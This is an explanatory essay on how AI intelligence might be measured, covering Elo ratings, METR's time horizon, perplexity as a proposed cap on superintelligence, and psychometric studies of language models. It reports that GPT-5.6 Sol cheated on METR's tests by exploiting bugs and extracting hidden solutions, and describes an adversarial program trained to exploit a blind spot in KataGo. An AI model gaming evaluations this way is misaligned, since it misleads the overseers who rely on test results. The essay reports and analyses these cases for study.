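Very large IQs still turn up in serious arguments. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred standard deviations above average, which is an IQ of 1,600 on the usual scale. The arithmetic resembles coin tossing. The number of heads in 10,000 tosses averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so all heads would be a hundred standard deviations above the mean. Hsu's figure describes how many favourable gene variants a person would carry, and nobody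 knows what such a person could do with them.

### Elo ratings and the Go programs

Chess players have a rating system in which a gap of a given size does predict something. It is named after its inventor, the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

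When two players have equal ratings, D is 0 and the expected score is one half. The best chess programs have ratings around 3,650 and Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated person, has about 2,840, so D is roughly 800. The exponent is then −2, which makes the program's expected score 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the program should score 99 points and Carlsen one, perhaps from two draws. The prediction is rough because the programs earned their ratings against other programs, while Carlsen earned his against people.

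By the same formula, the ratio of the two players' expected scores is 10^(D/400). Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies this ratio by ten, so a difference of 800 makes it 100 to 1. The ratio is meaningful, but it compares points won in a match and doesn't show that the program understands chess a hundred times as well. The ratings themselves form only an interval scale, since adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same.

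How far a machine can outperform a person also depends on the task. At noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw every game against a perfect machine. Chess allows a larger gap, and scientific research may allow an even larger one, though for some questions there may be hardly any.

Elo's formula assumes that a single number describes each player's strength. In 2022 a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave found an exception in Go. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any person. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering play towards a type of position that KataGo misjudged. By Elo's formula, a 97 per cent score means a lead of about 600 points. Yet ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned its strategy and won 14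 games out of 15 against a top program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this type to its training. In 2024, members of the team that found the attack tested that defence and two others: repeated training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. KataGo would still beat nearly every human opponent who didn't know the strategy. A rating predicts results against opponents like those it was calculated from, but a new kind of opponent can beat players with much higher ratings.

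### Speed, cost and number of copies

Some features of an AI, such as the time it takes to do a task, have a true zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in simulations Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75 minutes. Astra was therefore almost 1.9 times as fast. The score rose by much less, from 65.7 per cent for Sol to 72.6 per cent for Astra.

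A company can also count copies. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on OpenAI's internal data, found that the work agents do for each OpenAI researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per day, counting eight hours of continuous running as a workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026.

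The company also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. These answers measure the agents' perceived usefulness on a ratio scale, but not their intelligence, because a team might give up just as many colleagues to keep its electricity, which has no intelligence at all.

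Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence help separate these quantities. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, in the way that people think better than chimpanzees.

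Speed and the number of minds have units, so "10,000 times" could describe either. At 10,000 times human speed, a year of thought would take 53 minutes. The same figure could describe a collective such as the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, although those agents duplicated some work and put some effort into reading one another's messages. Most people would take "10,000 times smarter" to refer to quality, which has no unit.

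The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson debated superintelligence on Aaronson's blog in 2022, including whether speed alone is enough for it. Pinker doubted that superintelligence was a coherent idea. Aaronson replied with the case of an Einstein whose brain ran thousands of times faster. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first thoughts on gravity and acceleration to general relativity. At 10,000 times the speed, he would need about seven hours. It would be odd to deny that someone who produced theories of that quality so quickly was superintelligent.

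Pinker sees intelligence as a collection of mechanisms for solving problems, not a substance that a machine can have more of. He wrote in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that "understanding does not obey Moore's Law," because people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world. A faster Einstein would still have had to wait until the solar eclipse of 1919 for astronomers to measure how the sun bends starlight.

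Suppose a research project is 90 per cent thinking and 10 per cent waiting for experiments. Making the thinking 10,000 times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster, because the experiments still take as long as before. If thinking is only half of the work, the project becomes only about twice as fast. Pinker's objection is therefore strongest in experimental science and weakest in mathematics, which doesn't require waiting for experiments or observations.

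Speed may also add little without quality. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would add up to any human insight. Aaronson avoids this problem by starting with Einstein, but a language model's owner can't assume that the model thinks that well. If a model lacks some necessary idea, thousands of fast copies of it may never find that idea. Bostrom thinks the distinction between the three forms would matter less in the long run, since any of them could eventually build the other two.

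### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, tried to put difficulty on a ratio scale. Ordinary benchmarks don't allow comparisons over many years, because models soon get nearly everything right and researchers replace the test with a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains METR's solution. METR's researchers combined three sets of software tasks, from steps that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds to problems on which experts work for eight hours. They measured each task's difficulty by the time a human expert needs to complete it.

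A model attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its results. In simplified form the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the human time for a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. A task with t equal to h has even odds, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If b is 1, a task a quarter as long has odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. This is Elo's formula again, with the logarithm of the task's length in the place of the opponent's rating.

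The results have grown from seconds to hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures are how long the work takes a person, and the model may have run for much less time.

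The recent figures are also very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that METR's collection had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long those take people instead of measuring it. In January she had forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

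Cheating also complicated METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026. The model exploited bugs in the test software and extracted hidden solutions more often than any public model METR had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheated tasks counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of its estimates reliable, partly because only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

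METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

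A 40-hour week is 4,800 times GPT-3.5's 30 seconds, a multiple of about the size Son used. At the new pace, a 10,000-fold increase would take about four years. But both figures compare one machine with another. A person has no time horizon on this scale, because human completion times define it. A problem that nobody has solved has no human completion time either, so METR couldn't have placed the Navier–Stokes problem on the scale before OpenAI solved it. The method can measure how much of people's work a model can do, but not how far the model has gone beyond people.

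Some critics reject human time as a measure of difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed. Human time measures how hard a task is for people, which can differ from how hard it is for a machine. Copying out a telephone directory takes a person weeks and a computer a moment, while models long had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", which is easy for people. METR's curve works to the extent that the same tasks are hard for both, which is more likely within software engineering than across all mental work.

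In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin says METR drew its human testers from a small, biased sample of its own peers. He also criticizes the tasks, listing ways in which METR itself says they differ from real ones. A computer can score METR's tasks, they involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of limited resources.

OpenAI's own records support the worry about realism. In October its agents succeeded without help at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore below four hours, at most a tenth of METR's working week. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may give better agents harder ones. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports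 a rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark results and real work is large and growing.

METR found similarly uneven abilities in its November update. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore have a time horizon of a week on tasks with checkable answers and a much shorter one on work that depends on judgement.

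Another METR study found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses the result. The study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. "Twice as fast" makes sense even on an interval scale, just as one rate of warming in Celsius can be double another. Readers can easily mistake it for "twice as smart", a claim the index can't support.

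### How far an average person is from Einstein

Because intelligence has no agreed unit, people picture the gap between machines and humans by comparing it with gaps they know, such as the one between an average person and Einstein. If that gap is small, a machine that reaches the average should pass the best scientists almost at once and go far beyond them, whereas a large gap should take it years to cross.

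Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the gap in intelligence between the "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, he says people usually picture the two at opposite ends of a line. He instead draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all crowded near the left and most of the line beyond them. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and far more evolutionary change separates either of them from a chimpanzee. When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

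The two men may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky's argument is about the design of brains, while Hofstadter's answer makes more sense as a judgement about what brains achieve. A small difference in design can make a large difference in performance. For example, a car with a broken fuel pump is almost identical to a working car, but it won't run. Yudkowsky's case for the empty space on the right relies partly on science fiction, which he admits isn't evidence.

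Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies AI's history, looked at how long machines took to cross the range of human ability. Her results, which Slate Star Codex discusses, went against Yudkowsky's view. Chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. Go programs also improved gradually before AlphaGo's sudden leap. Progress was much faster in contest mathematics, where language models have competed only recently.

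| | Early result | Champion-level result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs play like the worst human players, 1950s | Deep Blue beats world champion Garry Kasparov, 1997 | Over 40 years |
| Go | Handtalk beats an 11-year-old who gives it 11 extra stones, 1997 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 19 years |
| Contest mathematics | Best model solves under 7 per cent of a set of competition problems, 2021 | Two companies' models reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | 4 years |

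Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also tested people on the competition problems they released in 2021. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics scored 40 per cent, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90 per cent. A Google model reached 50 per cent in mid-2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 per cent on a subset of the problems in September 2024. Models therefore went from scoring above the student to scoring above the medallist in a little over two years.

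The Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, has six hard problems worth 7 points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of gold, but experts had translated the problems into the formal language Lean for them, and one solution took three days. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, the minimum for gold, working from the problems in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem, though a few contestants did. Olympiad coordinators graded Google's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to grade its own.

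The record therefore supports Grace in chess and gives Yudkowsky some support in mathematics. A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested a reason for the difference. Early chess programs searched through possible moves, and looking one move further ahead multiplied the number of positions to examine, so exponentially faster computers brought only steady improvement. Strong human players examine few positions because they recognise which moves are worth considering. AlphaGo learned to do something similar. If this is right, the time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on its method and is weak evidence about the range itself.

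Alexander considers several other explanations for why AI is sometimes slow to cross the range of human ability, including a genetic one from Grace. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, so people's brains differ like copies of one machine with different damaged parts. People can therefore perform very differently even though their brains share nearly the same design. Alexander accepts this but thinks it leaves the larger puzzle unexplained, because a mouse should still be immeasurably further from an average person than that person is from Einstein.

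Alexander also suggests that human brains may be badly suited to chess. He imagines a girl with a powerful gaming computer on which her parents allow only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. The calculator would be very slow, however powerful the computer. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and the best players may have found more direct ways to use the brain's computing power. But Alexander doubts that this is the full explanation, because driving uses abilities that brains evolved for, seeing objects and moving among them. When he wrote, self-driving cars had nonetheless been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

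Another possibility is that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, with an average that falls in the human range. This fits the different-kind view best. Alexander finds it surprising that the average would fall in that range so often, though a commenter answers that people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance, which excludes tasks like adding up spreadsheets.

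His last explanation is that the everyday picture is right. He invents a "zoological IQ" on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale, people would all be far above other animals but also far from one another, so a machine improving at a steady rate would spend most of its time in the human range.

Alexander tests the idea on a measure that compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. People are further from chimpanzees (5 points) than chimpanzees are from mice (2 points) if we subtract the scores. If we divide them, the gap between chimpanzees and mice is larger, because chimpanzees score five times as much as mice and people score only three times as much as chimpanzees. The measure has a true zero, but we still can't tell which gap in intelligence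 is larger, because nobody knows whether intelligence grows with the difference or with the ratio.

### A limit on how much smarter AI may become

The lack of a unit became a practical problem on 30 November 2026, four weeks after Altman's claim in Abu Dhabi. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman added on X that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming" (reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI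 can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if they didn't.

It does suggest a measure, perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better and perfect prediction scores zero. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

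Pachocki had made the case for this measure the week before in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40 per cent), and the model that began solving open mathematical problems scored about 0.76 (47 per cent). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he can't say which. He suggests that a limit could be set there until people have better ways to monitor what models do.

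Log-perplexity has a true zero, but it is a ratio scale for prediction error, not intelligence. Part of any text is unpredictable, so even an ideal model would score above zero, and nobody knows what that minimum score is. If it is 0.50, the model that scored 0.76 has removed 47 per cent of GPT-3.5's avoidable error, and if it is 0.65, the figure is 68 per cent. Pachocki says small gains near the minimum will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, equal steps in log-perplexity wouldn't be equal steps in intelligence.

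Perplexity also misses much of what models have gained since 2023. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score. Yet METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2. The gain came mainly from reasoning training and other work after the first stage of training, which perplexity doesn't capture. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, a company could have made that whole advance without approaching the limit.

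Comparing scores between companies is hard too, because they divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own private code. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for one of its models only because it had access to the same test text and used the same tokens. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score doesn't prove a model's answers are accurate.

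The most serious difficulty with using perplexity to set a limit "relative to people" is that models passed people on this measure long ago. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had people guess the next token of ordinary web text. The participants did worse than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody would have called smarter than a scientist. Perplexity can rank similar models, but the gap between a person's score and a model's is almost no evidence of which is smarter.

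The other candidates also have gaps. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI suggested capping how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year and tracking the computing power and energy that developers used. Regulators can measure both, but better methods let a developer build a more capable model with the same computing power. A time horizon measures AI against the time people take to do tasks, but it stops being informative when tasks are too long for anyone to time. A list of specific abilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, would need no overall scale, but it would cover only dangers that someone had thought to test for.

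Altman and Brockman want passing the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether people can tell what a model is doing and why. This condition compares a model with its overseers and requires no unit of intelligence. One of two models with the same perplexity could pass and the other fail if only the first wrote out its reasoning in a form people could follow.

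## Reading a machine's score on a test

A test could show whether a machine or a person is more intelligent even without a unit of intelligence. When a company announces that its model has passed a medical examination, readers tend to draw the same conclusions they would about a person with the same mark. A person who passes can probably also get a clear history from a confused patient, because people with the abilities the examination covers usually have others that it doesn't. Whether this is also true of machines is a separate question.

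### What a person's score reveals

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists measure this tendency as a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relation. Correlations between people's scores on different mental tests are almost always positive and average about 0.45 to 0.50 (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*).

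The general factor, *g*, summarises this pattern. To find it, a statistician looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. In the simplest version, where k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, that sum accounts for

share of variance = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

where variance is a measure of how widely scores differ. Twelve tests with correlations of 0.47 give 51 per cent, while twelve unrelated tests would give only 8 per cent. Studies of people usually find a share of 40 to 50 per cent.

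The pattern doesn't prove that people have a single capacity that causes it. Krakauer (2026) applies this distinction between a pattern and its cause to machines in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern could arise without such a capacity. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test draws on 60 of them picked at random. Any two tests will share about 36 abilities, and their scores will correlate at about 0.6.

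*g* predicts how people do at things the tests didn't cover, whatever causes it. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found that *g* at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with national examination results at 16. Cognitive tests predict job performance less well. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that correlation at 0.31, so the tests account for only about a tenth of the variance in performance among workers.

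A machine can score well on a test without having any of the abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a student project that beat the average human score of 100 on some IQ tests. The program had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could only complete number series and fill in missing letters, which it did by checking for a few common types of pattern.

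Language models are far broader, but their scores can still mislead anyone who reads them as they would a person's. In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about half of a set of postgraduate science questions. Skilled people from other fields answered about a third, even with a search engine. Yet GPT-4o solved only about 5 per cent of puzzles from Chollet's ARC, where ordinary people average over 60 per cent. Its science score gave no sign of this gap, which later models closed.

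### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if equal scores stand for equal ability in every group that takes it. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) writes the condition as

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), for all x, w and v

- x is a taker's result on the test, which can be the whole set of answers.
- w is the ability or trait that the test is meant to measure.
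- v is anything else about the taker, here whether it is a person or a machine.
- F is the probability distribution of results, and the vertical bar means "given".

Once we know a test taker's ability, learning that the taker is a machine should not change which answers we expect.

Suppose a test has five long calculations and five puzzles about folded cubes, and people and machines have the following chances of solving them.

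| | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving a calculation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of solving a cube puzzle | 80% | 20% |
| Average score with 5 calculations and 5 cube puzzles | 5 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 |
| Average score with 8 calculations and 2 cube puzzles | 3.2 out of 10 | 6.8 out of 10 |

On one sitting of the first test, a person might solve all the cube puzzles and no calculations, while a machine does the reverse and gets the same total. Treating them as equally able fails the condition, because the chance of solving a calculation still depends heavily on whether a person or a machine is taking the test. As with the weights in the earlier four-task example, the mix of questions affects the comparison, and a test made up mostly of calculations would put the machine far ahead.

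Two people with the same total often fail different questions too, so one such pair proves nothing. Invariance concerns groups, so checking it requires many people and many models to answer the same questions. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for AI-specific tests, says comparisons between populations are valid only if invariance holds. If invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the trait works differently in machines, if they have it at all.

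Much of the direct evidence on language models comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models took a standard human questionnaire. They tended to agree with opposite statements, like a person who claims to be both talkative and quiet, and their answers didn't group into the five traits found in people's answers. In other work, translating a question changed models' scores by 5 to 20 per cent.

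These results carry over to ability tests only in part. Agreeing with everything doesn't raise a mathematics score, because the questions have right answers. But there is still reason to expect invariance to fail on some ability tests. Vocabulary is a good indicator of reasoning in people partly because they have to work out what most words mean from a few encounters. A model trained on billions of pages has met nearly every word many times, so its vocabulary is a poor indicator of how well it reasons.

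### The general factor among AI models

Researchers have looked for a general factor among AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, and removed near-copies, which left 591. Scores on 12 tests of mathematics, reading, reasoning and knowledge were all positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, well above the human figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found a single factor in results from 156 models.

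In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues identified three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, which is hard to explain with a single ability. But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual statistical measures. The factors were also positively correlated, so a general factor could underlie them.

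| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66%, plus a smaller factor for reading and knowledge |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | Largest component, about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
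| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Largest component, 90% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Krakauer used only five tests, and even five unrelated tests would give 20 per cent by the formula above. The studies also used different statistical methods.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, depends on such a common factor. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, so the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models that have taken several of them to join the benchmarks into one scale. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit the known scores using a curve of the form

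expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. As with Elo ratings, only the difference between C and D matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the index, then built from 39 benchmarks, predicts individual scores well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the figure was almost as high between different kinds of benchmark (0.68) as within one kind (0.79).

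The second-largest component in Epoch's data had borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working through tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". This suggests that a company's choices about what to train for affect its models' scores.

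Krakauer thinks the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 but only 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. But the second figure is based on just four models, so it is only a hint that models are specialising.

### Why the models' factor may not be *g*

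Psychologists sample people from a population, while developers build each new model to improve on the last. Later models therefore do better than earlier ones on every test, which is enough to produce strong correlations between test scores. Epoch AI warns of the same effect in benchmark results that span several years. Krakauer tried to remove it by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so progress over time explains only part of the general factor.

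The rest could come from training, since models learn from much of the same text and their developers work towards the same benchmarks. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to develop them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

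The difference matters most for tasks that nobody trained the model for, as in the dispute between realists and pluralists. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. It suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark follow the general factor, though outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence. Their tests were mostly verbal, with nothing on spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and may measure what models have learned more than how well they handle something new. They also mention general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer. A factor describes differences within the group that took the tests, so finding one in dogs and another in people doesn't put dogs and people on one scale. A common scale would also need measurement invariance, which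 means that the tests measure the same ability in the same way in both groups.

### An ability profile for AGI

A test can report a profile of separate abilities instead of one score. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Bengio, Marcus and many others, proposes such a profile. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores ten abilities at up to 10 points each. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used map of human abilities with *g* at the top.

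| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zero for storing memories is more informative than the total. A new colleague learns over months who does what and which methods have failed, but GPT-5's network kept nothing from its conversations. Developers can work around this with a harness that saves notes and later gives them back to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues say this covers up a missing ability, though a business that only wants the job done may not care whether the ability is missing.

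Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero, because neither could store long-term memories. The list of abilities is also based on human test scores, which psychologists used to group mental tasks, and models' abilities may group differently.

The profile can't test Altman's claim because it caps the score for each ability at 10 points. A machine far better than any mathematician would get the same 10 for mathematics as GPT-5. Even a total of 100 would mean only that the machine had reached the level of a well-educated adult.

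### Leaked and faulty questions

A model can answer a question correctly because the answer was in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that tests for people have a similar problem with leaked papers and coaching. However, no student has read a large part of the internet before an examination.

Researchers can detect contamination by writing a fresh version of a test. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models scored about the same on both sets. Contamination had therefore raised some scores, but it did not account for most of the models' ability.

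Faulty questions can also make scores too low. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in open-source software, and a model passes a task if its repair satisfies automatic checks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct repairs, for example by requiring a function name that the task description never mentioned. That is about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark.

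OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The two defects can combine when a test requires a name that the task doesn't mention. A model that remembers the original repair can supply the name and pass, but one that has never seen the task may fail even if it writes good code. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect better memory of the tasks.

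### Failures caused by the format

A wrong answer doesn't always show that the ability is missing. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker can stumble over a sentence when tired. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in a 2020 paper that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, and that both should be tested under comparable constraints. For example, a person who sees a picture for a tenth of a second has a harder task than a program that can process every pixel.

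The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024) that people readily excuse a human failure as tiredness or a misunderstanding, but treat a machine's failure as proof that it lacks the ability. They discuss a study in which language models did worse than people at judging sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. Only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind gave a model a short prompt with a few examples, it did as well as the people or better.

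In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles above a certain difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and the models had to write out every move. Solving it with n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Critics replied that a model could have the right method and still reach its output limit before listing every move. They also found that the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving some of the study's river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

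The answer format doesn't explain every failure, since some models made mistakes well before they reached the output limit. A fair check is to keep the problem and change the format, for instance by asking for a short program that prints the moves. If the model then succeeds, the original failure is stronger evidence of trouble with long lists than of trouble with planning, though it still matters to anyone who needs a long list.

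### Mitchell's proposals for better experiments

Melanie Mitchell thinks researchers should study AI as psychologists study babies and animals, which can't explain how they reached an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, as a warning to researchers. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof in Berlin in the early 1900s. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had been responding to small movements that people made when he reached the right number.

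Pfungst succeeded because he tested another explanation. Research on babies shows how easily researchers can miss an alternative explanation. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and most then reached for the helper. Five years later, Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber also bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce only after it was pushed down, babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it.

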